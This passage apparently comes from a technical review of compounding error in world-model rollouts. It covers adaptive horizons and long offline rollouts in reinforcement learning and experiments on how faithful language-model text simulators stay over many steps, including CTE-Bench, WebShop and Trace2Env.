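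They tested the method in a four-room maze, using a model that was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. An agent with a fixed horizon of five steps failed to learn. The adaptive agent used almost no lookahead in the fourth room and learned faster than an agent without a model. The method also helped when the model ignored the maze's walls. When the model was perfect everywhere, the adaptive and fixed agents did equally well.

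These flawed models never changed, so their errors were easy to estimate. When the agent learned its model during the task, the basic method brought no gain because the error estimates lagged behind the changing model. Xiao and colleagues restored the gain by training the model only on the half of each batch with the smallest estimated errors, so it became accurate in the easy parts of the environment. In the same experiments, a fixed horizon of one step worked better than three or five steps in every task.

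### Rollouts of hundreds of steps

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained agents successfully on rollouts of several hundred steps. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. Researchers usually keep rollouts short and penalise actions that the recordings don't cover. When Ni and colleagues removed the penalties, short rollouts failed.

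The failures came from the terminal value estimate, V. With a horizon of H steps, the agent learns the value of an action from this target, in which r̂ is an imagined reward:

r̂₁ + g · r̂₂ + … + g^(H−1) · r̂_H + g^H · V(ŝ_H)

If every rollout starts from a recorded state and stops after H steps, the agent can reach some states only at the end of a rollout. It uses its value estimates for those states but never updates them directly. If an estimate is too high, the policy learns to move toward that state, and the agent gets no real experience that would expose the mistake. Longer rollouts help because discounting shrinks the estimate's weight. With a discount factor of g = 0.99, the weight is 95% after five steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512.

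Ni and colleagues still had to control the model's errors. They trained an ensemble of 100 models and stopped each rollout when the models disagreed more than they did on any of the recorded data. They also used layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals to a fixed size and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without it, the predicted states of a simulated running robot grew to extreme values after about ten steps. Layer normalization prevents this growth but doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

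In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th-percentile rollout was between 64 and 512 steps long, and the longest was between 256 and 1,000. The table shows average scores when Ni and colleagues used fewer models or stopped rollouts earlier. In the 99% column, for example, a rollout stops once disagreement exceeds the level found in 99% of the recorded data. The last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

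| Benchmark | Full method | 20 models | 5 models | Stop at 99% | Stop at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Adroit robot hand | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| AntMaze navigation | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

Stopping early hurt performance far more than using fewer models did, except in AntMaze. With the strictest stopping rule, scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets, and in these failures the agent's value estimates far exceeded its actual returns.

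This is strong evidence that long rollouts can work, but it doesn't show that they beat short rollouts combined with penalties. The new method set records on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. The best existing methods still scored higher on average, with 83.6 against 80.1 on D4RL's walking and running tasks and 73.3 against 64.7 on NeoRL. The gap was much wider in AntMaze, at 64.9 against 28.8 over all six tasks. Adding a penalty for uncertainty also helped the new method on some datasets. On one Hopper dataset it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, so the policy may have been exploiting errors in its model there.

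Other long-rollout methods penalize uncertainty. According to Ni and colleagues, MOReL (2020) ran rollouts of up to 500 steps by ending them, with a large penalty, at any state where its models disagreed too much. ADM-v2 (2026) simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Ni and colleagues report that its long rollouts help most when the penalty for uncertainty is strong, and that very long ones can do harm when it is weak.

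These results are compatible with the earlier failure of 200-step rollouts on Hopper. Janner and colleagues' agent kept collecting real data, which corrected its value estimates, so it had less to gain from reducing its reliance on those estimates. Its rollouts also had a fixed length, so they continued even where the model had become unreliable.

### Rewards that come only at the end

Another reason to prefer longer rollouts is that they gave better policies in experiments by Tang and colleagues. They took a pretrained robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands, left it unchanged, and trained a small second policy inside the world model to correct the robot's movements. They compared imagined rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 robot steps on a set of long manipulation tasks.

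Their explanation is that the reward is sparse. The robot receives 1 when a detector classifies the task as complete and 0 at every other moment. A rollout that stops before completion contains only zeros, so the policy can't learn from it which corrections were good. Suppose a successful episode lasts 250 steps and rollouts start at random points along it. If the robot keeps its usual pace, a 10-step rollout can reach the end from only 4% of the starting points, and a 50-step rollout from 20%.

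The design made short rollouts especially weak. Tang and colleagues used no terminal value estimate, so a rollout's last step counted only for its immediate reward. Information about success could reach earlier states only where rollouts overlapped. In the file example, this would be like scoring a plan at zero unless the simulation ran until the colleague received the figures.

Choosing better starting points can provide some of the benefits of a longer rollout. Tang and colleagues began training from states close to completion and gradually moved the starting points back. This worked better than choosing them evenly or always favouring late ones.

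Each prediction covers five steps, so the model took its own output as input only nine times in a 50-step rollout. The longest rollouts tested reached as far ahead as the pretrained policy plans its movements, so the experiment doesn't show at what point longer rollouts would start to do harm.

### Failures with other causes

In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers blame compounding error too readily. They suspect that world models continue a pattern of motion without representing the forces behind it, such as friction. The idea came partly from research on self-driving cars, including a study in which a small network given only the car's own motion predicted its path about as well as a planner with cameras.

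Their own experiment used a simulated two-legged walker. When they lowered the friction of the ground from half its normal value to a tenth, the walker's real reward fell from about 650 to about 200. They then measured how far each step of the motion departed from a constant-velocity path. The departures grew as friction fell in the real simulator, but friction made no detectable difference in the imagined rollouts, even when the model had trained on many levels of friction. Noise in the joint positions did change the imagined motion.

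The model received only five observations before each rollout, covering less than one stride, and these may have contained too little evidence of how slippery the ground was. Over 64 steps, the predicted motion also deviated from constant velocity about 30 times as much as the real motion did. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that the model did not account for friction than to the claim that it followed simple motion.

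An error of this kind is present from the first step but may take time to show. Friction had no detectable effect over 16 steps even in the real simulator, so a short accuracy test would have missed the problem. A policy that Schäfer and colleagues trained on 64-step rollouts earned about 400 points, compared with about 955 for one trained on 15-step rollouts. They don't claim that the friction problem caused the lower score, since long-horizon training can become unstable for several reasons.

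A planner can also fail when its model is usable. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (2026), Vesessook and Yang studied planners that optimise a plan of H steps but execute only the first K before planning again. Many such planners score a plan by how close its state at step H is to the goal, although the agent never follows the plan that far.

A robot that plans ten steps ahead and executes two before replanning can fail to reach its goal even with a perfect model. A plan that waits for two steps and then goes to the goal may end in the same place as a plan that sets off at once, so both get the same score. If the robot picks the waiting plan every time it replans, it never arrives.

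Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the state at step K fixed planning on two of the standard tasks they tested, and that adding up scores along the whole plan largely fixed it on the wider set. Neither method was enough on a navigation task in which the direct route to the goal was misleading. The best planner with a single score succeeded 26.5% of the time there, while planners given intermediate waypoints and a local controller succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time.

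Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, executed the plans that two published planners had considered. In PointMaze, a maze task, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes. Yet the top-scoring plan at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random candidate from the same search. A wide search and frequent replanning helped the agent succeed despite the poor ranking. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a planner's scores rank plans well.

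These findings complicate any experiment that varies the horizon. If the planner scores only the final state, a longer horizon also moves the scored state further from the steps the agent will execute. Success could then fall as the horizon grows, even if the model made no errors.

### From robots to text

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, study environments that are closer to those of language agents. The state is a network whose nodes are agents, tools or tasks and whose links show which depends on which. When a model predicts both, errors about the nodes cause errors about the links, and the reverse. Song and Cai's bound gives the combined growth rate per step as

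½ · [(a + d) + √((a − d)² + 4bc)]

Here a is how strongly errors about nodes carry over to the next step, d is the same for links, and b and c are how strongly each kind of error affects the other. If a and d are both 0.9, each kind of error shrinks by 10% per step on its own. But if b and c are both 0.2, the combined rate is 1.1, and the errors grow by 10% per step. Something similar could happen in the file example, where a false belief that report.txt exists leads the simulator to invent its contents, and the invented contents then support the belief.

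The experiments fit the theory only loosely. Song and Cai estimated how strongly each type of network should amplify errors. The fully connected network had by far the highest estimate, about 225, but it had the lowest error after 32 steps, and none of its three runs diverged. Networks in which a few nodes have most of the links had an estimate of only about 24, but all three runs diverged. The node states were also lists of numbers rather than text, so the setup only partly resembles a language-model world model.

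Errors should also feed back into later predictions in text, because this requires only that a model reads its own outputs. Model exploitation should carry over too, because a language agent picks the plan with the highest score, and a rating such as "on track" resembles the progress estimate that misled Tang and colleagues' robot. Exploitation is weaker when the agent compares only a few plans. In the earlier example with plans worth 10 points, the best-looking of three plans would score about 10.8, compared with 12.5 for the best of 100. Training a language agent inside a text simulator would make exploitation stronger again, because the policy would have many more chances to find the simulator's mistakes.

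Restarting from real states is easy with text. A new rollout can start at any point in a saved terminal session, as long as the model also receives the earlier commands, such as the one that deleted report.txt.

The methods for deciding when to stop a rollout are harder to transfer to language models. Xiao and colleagues' agent adds up distances between predicted and real states, and layer normalization limits the size of a numerical change. Neither has an obvious counterpart in text, so language agents with an adaptive horizon need another signal.

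Ensembles also take much more compute with language models. Ni and colleagues could train 100 small networks in about six hours on a single graphics card, but training 100 large language models that way would be impossible. Developers can instead sample one language model many times and check whether the answers agree. But the answers can share a mistake because they all come from the same trained model. If the model no longer accounts for the deletion, a hundred samples might all list report.txt.

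## How long simulated text environments stay true to the real ones

Researchers test a text simulator on one step by giving it the true history and an action, then comparing its prediction with what the real environment does. A rollout is harder to test because the simulator's own outputs replace the true history, and an agent may act on them. An influential early study ran only the one-step test and used the result to calculate accuracy over longer rollouts.

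### Ten steps by calculation

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 31 small text games about everyday and scientific tasks. For each prediction, GPT-4 received the complete true state of the game and an action, usually with the game's rules, and wrote out the next state. Its best accuracy was 59.9% when something in the game changed.

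GPT-4 predicted the direct effects of an action more accurately than the changes the game made afterward. For example, if the agent turns on a tap, the direct effect is that the tap is running, and the game then fills the cup underneath. GPT-4 got at most 77.1% of the direct changes right, compared with 49.7% of the later ones. Its errors were concentrated in properties that require arithmetic or background knowledge, such as temperature. When it had to predict both kinds of change at once, it more often left out the later ones.

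Four of the researchers made the same predictions by hand for five of the games that GPT-4 predicted least accurately. They were right 80% of the time, while GPT-4 was right about half the time on the same sample.

Wang and colleagues raised 0.599, GPT-4's accuracy on steps that change the state, to the tenth power and concluded that average accuracy would fall below 1% after ten steps. They didn't run a ten-step rollout. Their calculation applies the geometric rule as if every step changed something. In practice many actions change nothing, but accounting for them makes little difference, because GPT-4 still had to copy out the whole state and did so correctly only 63.5% of the time in the same set-up. With five steps of each kind, the chance of a perfect rollout would still be about 0.8%.

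The rule's other assumptions, that errors are independent and that every error is fatal, matter more.

### Forty calls with no correction

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) measures recursive rollouts directly. Each of its 255 tests uses a small program that stores data between calls, such as a bank ledger, a shopping cart or a file system. The language model reads the program's code and a record of earlier calls. The test then makes one small change to the code or the stored data, and the model predicts the program's responses to the next 40 calls, one at a time. Running the program gives the true responses.

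The edit can have indirect effects. In one test, the program limits how many requests a user can make, and the edit makes it reject any request of size 1. The eighth call is a request of size 1, so the edited program rejects it. The ninth is a request of size 3, which the program accepts with or without the edit. But the running total after the ninth call is now 3 instead of 4, and a simulator can get this right only by keeping track of the earlier rejection. The deleted file in the earlier example poses the same problem.

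Zhang tested four models under three conditions. The prompt included the true responses to the new calls made so far, the model's own predictions of those responses, or nothing about those calls. The table compares the first two conditions, both for all responses and for the ones that the change affects.

| Model | All responses, true history | First wrong call, predicted | First wrong call, measured | Affected responses, true history | Affected responses, own predictions |
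|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 75.1% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 61.2% | 27.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 3.6 | 4.2 | 61.7% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65.6% | 2.9 | 3.2 | 54.3% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.8% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 58.4% | 27.3% |

The predicted column comes from the geometric rule, under which the first error occurs after 1/e calls on average, where e is the one-step error rate. Until a model makes its first error, its predictions are identical to the true responses, so it receives the same prompt in both of the table's conditions. One-step accuracy should therefore predict when the first error occurs, and it does so to within one call for all four models.

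The rule becomes less accurate further into the rollout. By this rule, a one-step accuracy of 75.1%, the highest in the table, implies that 5.7% of rollouts are still perfect after ten calls and 0.001% after forty. The best result in Zhang's experiment was 9.8% after ten calls, and DeepSeek V4-Flash predicted 3 of the 255 rollouts (1.2%) perfectly to the end. The rule gives estimates that are too low when some tests are much easier than others, as with the simple and messy folders in the earlier example.

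A model can still predict many responses correctly after its first error. DeepSeek V4-Flash got 53.6% of responses right in calls 21 to 40, when nearly every rollout already contained a mistake. A model that gets one bank account's balance wrong, for instance, can still predict another's correctly.

Accuracy falls much more on the responses that the change affects. On these, DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 61.2% when it was given the true history to 27.1% when it was given its own predictions. These are the responses an agent most needs when it simulates a change before making it. Overall accuracy can hide this problem because most responses are the same with or without the change. A simulator that ignored the change would get every affected response wrong but still get 75.7% of all responses right, more than any of the four models.

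The program writes every response in a fixed format, so differences in wording can't explain these errors. But some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors come from formatting, since about 14% of its responses were unreadable even when it was given the true history.

None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, and Zhang ran the first three with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a slightly smaller set of tests, switching it on raised DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy on affected responses from 62.3% to 81.1% when the prompt included the true history. When the prompt left out the preceding new calls and their responses, reasoning raised accuracy only from 24.6% to 34.5%. A stronger simulator should make its first error later. At 99% one-step accuracy, the geometric rule implies that the first error would come at the hundredth call on average.

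Image-based simulators also get worse as rollouts get longer. *Infinite-Dreamer*, the simulator in *Imagine to Act* (2026), generates images of app screens from an agent's actions. Its quality score fell from 70.7 after one step to 48.8 after ten. This score can't be compared with the geometric rule because it isn't a probability of being right.

### How far failures cluster

*PAN 2* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides another check on independence. Its simulator, also called PAN 2, uses a language model to describe what will happen next and a video model to turn the description into a clip. The researchers wrote 100 plans for everyday chores, each with three to six steps. In one plan, a person turns right, picks up a hammer, turns back and puts the hammer in a box. A separate AI model judged whether each step happened in the video.

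PAN 2 completed 75.1% of the steps and 34.0% of the full plans, the best result of the six simulators tested. The plans have 4.56 steps on average, so if steps failed independently at the same rate, about 0.751^4.56, or 27%, of plans would succeed. Variation in plan length could raise this to 30% at most. If every simulation instead got all its steps right or all of them wrong, 75.1% of plans would succeed. The measured 34.0% is much closer to the rate expected from independent failures.

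The weakest simulator shows a similar excess of completed plans. It completed 38.5% of steps, so at most 3% of its plans would succeed if steps succeeded independently, but every simulator completed at least 4.0% of plans. A mixture of easy and hard plans could produce gaps of this size.

Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of all six simulators:

F = S^k · e^(−c(1 − S))

F is the share of plans completed, S is the share of steps completed, and k and c are constants fitted to the data. With c = 0, this is the geometric rule for a plan of k steps. The curve predicts that raising step completion from 75% to 90% would raise plan completion from about a third to about two thirds. Even if the failed steps were spread across as many plans as possible, at least 48% of plans would succeed at 90% step completion, because each failed plan must contain at least one failed step.

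This experiment tests whether failures at different steps are related, but not whether one error causes the next. PAN 2 received each plan whole and simulated it in a single pass, so it never took a finished step as the input to a new prediction. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with those of human annotators, at about 0.6. If the judge wrongly failed some steps at random, the failures would look more independent than they were.

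In a separate demonstration, PAN 2 ran recursively, with each clip starting from the last frame of the one before and a written memory recording where objects were and what state they were in. An agent cooked pasta in a simulated kitchen over 19 actions. The stove went from two burners to four, the sink changed shape, and pasta appeared in the colander before the agent had drained it. The agent still finished the task, because the objects it needed stayed where it had found them. The rollout would have failed an exact comparison early on, although most of its errors didn't matter for the task.

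### Inexact predictions, successful actions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured both exact accuracy and task success. They used five text environments:

- ALFWorld, the game of household chores described earlier
- SciWorld, a game of simple science experiments
- TextWorld, a set of text adventures
- WebShop, a simulated online store
- StableToolBench, a collection of calls to software tools

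They recorded GPT-4o playing 40,000 episodes in each of the three games and 70,000 in WebShop, and kept both failures and successes. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing examples. They then fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on this data to predict the environment's response from the history and the latest action.

In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. It had no complete description in TextWorld or WebShop, so it had to infer more of the hidden state.

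Li and colleagues measured one-step accuracy by giving the simulator a real history and asking it to predict the next response. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the true response word for word and correctly said whether the task was complete. They first prompted seven existing models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in the three games, reaching 77% in ALFWorld, 73% in SciWorld and 49% in TextWorld after seeing three examples. GPT-5's accuracy in TextWorld rose from 9% without examples to 44% with three. Three examples can hardly teach a model how a whole game works, so much of this gain probably came from learning the game's phrasing.

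Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect in ALFWorld and SciWorld, and in StableToolBench it matched 48.9% of responses exactly, where every prompted model had scored zero. Even a version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the basic workings of the three games. More data stopped helping after about 20,000 episodes in the games and 70,000 in WebShop, but accuracy in StableToolBench was still rising at 160,000 examples.

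Li and colleagues then had seven agents, each built on a different language model, act inside the fine-tuned simulator. They replayed the agents' actions in the real environment and compared the results with those the agents got by acting there directly. They left out StableToolBench because it has only single-step tasks. The averages for the Qwen simulator are below, with the geometric rule's predictions for ten steps.

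| Environment | One-step exact match | Ten exact steps in a row, predicted | Direct success | Success in the simulator | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.87% | 98.7% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.60% | 86.8% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.60% | 3.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.05% | 9.5% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

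The Llama simulator did about as well, with ratios of 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76. Its published average for replay success in SciWorld, 30.52%, is a misprint. The seven agents' results average 40.54%, which agrees with the ratio of 0.89.

The gap between exact accuracy and success is largest in TextWorld. By the geometric rule, only 3% of ten-step rollouts would match the real game exactly, but agents succeeded on replay 92% as often as when they played directly.

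Some of the gap comes from the differences in wording described earlier. A real mistake can also be harmless. If the simulator misdescribes a table in a room the agent is only walking through, the error may not change the agent's next action.

The consistency ratio also does not measure fidelity, because a replay uses only the agent's actions, not the simulator's text. Any winning sequence of actions counts as a success, even if every description the simulator gave was wrong. Winning was also easy, since all seven agents won at least 97% of the games they played directly. The ratio compares overall success rates, so an agent could in principle win different games in the two conditions and still have a ratio of 1.

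By a rough calculation, few of the mismatches mattered. If every TextWorld game took ten steps and only the simulator's mistakes lowered success, a ratio of 0.92 would mean that 0.8% of steps contained a mistake that lost the game. The simulator failed to match the game's exact text on 29.4% of steps, so only about one mismatch in 35 would have made the agent lose.

### The search results in WebShop

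WebShop's simulator had a higher exact-match accuracy than TextWorld's but a much lower consistency ratio. So we can't use exact-match accuracy to determine which of two simulated environments an agent can rely on more.

Li and colleagues attribute the low ratio mainly to the variety of WebShop's search results. The simulator has to predict which products a search will return, and the agent's history doesn't show what the store has in stock. If the simulator invents a suitable product, the agent may choose it in the simulation, but the same click does nothing useful in the real store.

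To test this, they started the rollouts from real search results and had the simulator predict the rest. The consistency ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100% with the GPT-4o agent, the only one for which they report this result. This suggests that most of the inconsistency came from missing information at the start, since the simulator could handle the later steps once it had a real list of products. In the file example, the equivalent would be to run one command that lists the folder and give the simulator the output before the rollout begins.

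The averages in the table also show that the WebShop simulator overstated the agents' success only slightly, at 21.8% of tasks in the simulator and 20.1% on replay. The ratio was low because the agents succeeded in 30.2% of tasks when they used the real store. A low ratio can therefore come from a simulator that makes tasks harder than they really are, as well as from one that reports false successes. The TextWorld simulator erred towards false successes, with a success rate of 99.9% in the simulator and 91.6% on replay.

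### Agents that behave differently from the training data

The consistency ratio also depends on which agent uses the simulator. These are the results for four of the seven agents with the Qwen simulator.

| Agent | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
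| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

GPT-4o-mini, the weakest agent, won every TextWorld game inside the simulator, but only 69% of the replays in the real environment. Li and colleagues explain that the simulator was trained on GPT-4o's play, and weaker agents often take actions that GPT-4o wouldn't, so the training data has few examples of what those actions lead to.

Their summary that stronger agents such as GPT-5 and Claude are reliably above 90% holds in ALFWorld and TextWorld, but both agents fell just short of that in SciWorld and well short in WebShop. Low success rates also make some ratios unstable. GPT-4o-mini's ratio of 0.16 in WebShop reflects a drop in success rate from 6% to 1%, and its perfect ratio in ALFWorld comes from a success rate of 7.7% both directly and on replay.

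If the explanation is right, training on episodes from a wider range of agents should help. Li and colleagues tested this in SciWorld by comparing a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o episodes with one trained on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, was 0.49 with the first simulator and 0.81 with the second.

More varied training data helped the weakest agent, but it didn't make the simulator more reliable for every agent. Across the four agents missing from the mixed data, average success on replay barely changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%, while average success inside the simulator rose from 25.9% to 43.5%. The first simulator underestimated these agents, and the one trained on mixed data overestimated them by about ten percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose episodes were in the mixed data, did worse on replay with the new simulator,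 at 49.7% compared with 57.4%.

Unusual actions are a particular problem when an agent uses a simulator to plan ahead. The agent simulates bad actions as well as good ones, but a simulator built from competent play was trained on few examples of bad ones. Recordings of careful users, for example, might contain very few cases in which someone deletes a file and then needs it.

New surroundings reduced the simulator's fidelity less than new behaviour did. When Li and colleagues changed the room layouts in ALFWorld or introduced new types of room, success rates in the simulator stayed close to those in the real game. But the simulator received a full description of each new room, so it had to apply familiar rules to a new layout but did not have to predict the layout itself.

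### Success that exists only in the simulator

The fine-tuned simulators estimated success fairly accurately in most environments, but a prompted simulator can greatly overestimate it. Long and colleagues compared the prompted ALFWorld simulator described earlier with their own system, Trace2Env, and repeated the comparison in SciWorld.

| Environment | Simulator | Direct success | Success in the simulator | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
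|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Prompted | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.032 |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.914 |
| SciWorld | Prompted | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.529 |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.706 |

In both environments, the less faithful simulator had the higher success rate, so an experimenter who looked only at success inside the simulator would have picked the wrong one.

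The episode with the unsupported "put" command shows how this happens. The agent had to find two tissue boxes and place them on a coffee table. By turn 17 it was holding the second of the game's numbered boxes.

| Turn | Agent's action | Prompted simulator | Real game on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Put tissue box 2 on the coffee table | The box is on the table | Nothing happens |
| 19 | Take tissue box 3 from the dresser | The agent picks up the box | Nothing happens, because the agent is still holding box 2 |
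| 21 | Put tissue box 3 on the coffee table | The box is on the table and the task is complete | Nothing happens |

The game's command for placing an object is "move", so the actions at turns 17 and 21 could not have worked. The action at turn 19, taking a box, was valid and failed only because the agent's hands were still full. The simulator's response at turn 19 was consistent with its false report at turn 17.

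The simulator apparently did not model which commands the game accepts, and would have been just as wrong at turn 1. This is still compounding error, but it didn't grow from a small inaccuracy. Most ALFWorld tasks require the agent to put an object somewhere. If the agent usually typed "put", the same mistake would have ruined nearly every episode, which would explain a replay rate as low as 3%.

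Trace2Env gives the simulator more information about the environment and a better record of what has changed. Before any rollouts, a language model reads recordings of real episodes and compiles a reference file of valid actions, rules and examples. For ALFWorld, the model compiled this file from 40 successful episodes, none from the test tasks. During a rollout, a second language model uses the file and a running record of the current state to propose a response and any changes to the state. An ordinary program checks the changes before saving them.

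In the tissue-box task, the agent made the same mistake with Trace2Env, but the simulator replied that nothing had happened. The agent checked its inventory, found it was still carrying the box, tried another version of "put", and eventually asked for help. The list of commands included "move", and the agent finished the task at turn 29. Its actions also worked in the real game. The realistic error messages gave the agent a chance to correct itself, which it didn't have when the prompted simulator falsely reported success.

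The improvement in ALFWorld, from 3 successful replays out of 100 to 85, is far too large to be chance. The SciWorld test used only 40 tasks, so the difference between 45% and 60% is six tasks and could be luck. Trace2Env still overestimated success there by 27.5 percentage points. Because the prompted simulator had no access to the recordings, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing the game's commands and how much from keeping track of the state.

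A difference this large would have been hard to predict from one-step tests. Long and colleagues also scored single predictions in seven other environments, including terminals, websites and shopping systems. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, Trace2Env raised the average score from 69.5 to 75.9 out of 100. In the terminal tests, removing the record of the current state lowered the score by only about one point, and even that could be noise. The prompt contained the true history, so the model could usually work out the state from that. The record should matter more in a rollout, where the history may be false, but they didn't test removing it there.

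The extra reliability requires more compute. In the terminal tests, Trace2Env made about five model calls per prediction and cost about 19 cents, compared with one call and 4 cents for simple prompting. At those prices, three ten-step rollouts would cost about $5.60 instead of $1.20, not counting the agent's own calls.

Developers of trained simulators have started testing for these failures separately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language-model world model for seven kinds of environment, checks whether the simulator returns an error when a command should fail. It also checks pairs of steps where the second depends on the first, such as writing a file and later reading it, to see whether the second response reflects the change. Training improved performance on both tests.

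## Experiments that change how the rollout is computed

A long rollout can go wrong because the model takes its own earlier mistakes as input, and because it runs for many steps without any real observations. Both problems get worse as the rollout gets longer, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which one is responsible. Researchers can separate them by changing how the model computes the rollout while keeping the task the same. If feeding predictions back causes the decline, a model that never takes its own predictions as input should lose less accuracy.

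*Beyond Myopic World Models* leaves open whether direct prediction can be accurate enough at long range to be worth using. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues compared direct prediction with recursion on text and added their own method.

### Listing the changes in one call

In structured prediction, the new method, the model reads all the actions in one call, as in direct prediction, but it lists the changes each action makes instead of writing only the final state. An ordinary program then applies those changes to the starting state in order. Here is how that would work in the file example if the folder held only report.txt and notes.txt.

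| Command | Change the model writes | Folder after the program applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete report.txt | Remove report.txt | notes.txt |
| Create a folder called archive | Add archive | notes.txt, archive (empty) |
| Move notes.txt into archive | Move notes.txt | archive (holding notes.txt) |
| Read report.txt | None | archive (holding notes.txt) |

A last call turns the final state into the text that the terminal would print. Since report.txt is no longer on the list, the model is more likely to write an error message. The model lists only what each action changes and everything else stays as it was, so facts can't get lost in copying. In a side test on 500 examples, this method scored 55.6 out of 100 for factual accuracy, compared with 49.9 for rewriting the whole state after every action.

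Some feedback remains in structured prediction because a language model writes one token at a time, so its changes for steps 1 and 2 can affect the change it writes for step 3. If it leaves out the deletion of report.txt, the program will keep that file on the list. But the true starting state and the full list of commands stay in the model's context throughout, unlike when each call is given only the last predicted state.

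When a model predicts a list of changes, the program that applies them may matter as much as the list. Li and colleagues' survey of text world models reports that WebDreamer was also tested with short descriptions of what changes on a web page. These worked about as well as full pages over short horizons but got worse fastest as the horizon grew. This may be because WebDreamer had no stored page for a program to update.

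### The same target from further away

Accuracy can fall with depth simply because the later moments of an episode are harder to predict. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with a fixed-target design. They had each model predict the same real observation, for example the one after step 30, from earlier and earlier starting points, first step 29, then step 27, and so on back to step 20.

The experiments used three environments. ScienceWorld (also called SciWorld) is a game of simple science experiments. CEO-Bench simulates a company, and each week the agent sets its price, capacity and spending. Jericho is a collection of text adventures, including *Zork*. Every trained model started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and learned from the same recordings. Some predicted from the raw history, and others first condensed it into a written state.

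The ScienceWorld score measures how many facts in the prediction are right, such as which room the agent is in and what the room contains. The CEO-Bench score measures how close the predicted cash, subscribers, business customers' seats and open issues are to the actual values. A perfect prediction scores 100 on either.

| Method | ScienceWorld, 1 step | ScienceWorld, 10 steps | CEO-Bench, 1 step | CEO-Bench, 10 steps |
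|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, from history | 94.5 | 73.7 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Direct, from history | 97.0 | 79.6 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| Recursive, from written state | 93.3 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 72.2 |
| Direct, from written state | 91.5 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 78.5 |
| Structured | 96.4 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 |

The structured method did best at ten steps in both environments, but every method lost accuracy between one step and ten. On ScienceWorld, recursion lost 20.8 points and direct prediction from the history lost 17.4. Direct prediction never reads a predicted state, so most of recursion's loss must have a cause other than errors in the predicted states it reads.

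Missing information is the most likely explanation. At a horizon of ten, the model hasn't seen the latest observations. On CEO-Bench, these would have shown new customers and cancellations, which depend only partly on the agent's actions. The company also changes a lot over ten weeks. Repeating the last real observation scored 90.1 one week ahead and 59.2 ten weeks ahead.

The information a model carries forward may matter more than whether it works recursively. On ScienceWorld, the recursive model with a written state lost 7.9 points over the ten steps, only slightly more than the structured method's 7.0. However, the models with a written state also had extra training, which may explain part of this result.

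On Jericho, recursion from the history predicted the text better than the structured method over short rollouts. At one step, its wording overlapped with the true text by 38.0 points out of 100, compared with 25.5 for the structured method. The two were level at five steps (25.2 and 25.1), and by twenty steps the structured method led by 24.2 to 15.1. Recursion also predicted the game's score more closely up to five steps. An agent that looks only a few moves ahead in such a game would do better with the recursive model.

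At one step, no prediction has been fed back yet, so recursion can't explain that early lead. Most of the lead probably comes from reading the game's own text, since the recursive model with a written state scored only 24.7.

### How much recursion adds

The best estimate of recursion's own effect comes from matched pairs of models on CEO-Bench. At each of three stages of training, Wang and colleagues compared a recursive model with a non-recursive one that had the same data and the same kind of training. Averaged over all horizons, the recursive model scored 0.8, 2.3 and 3.1 points lower.

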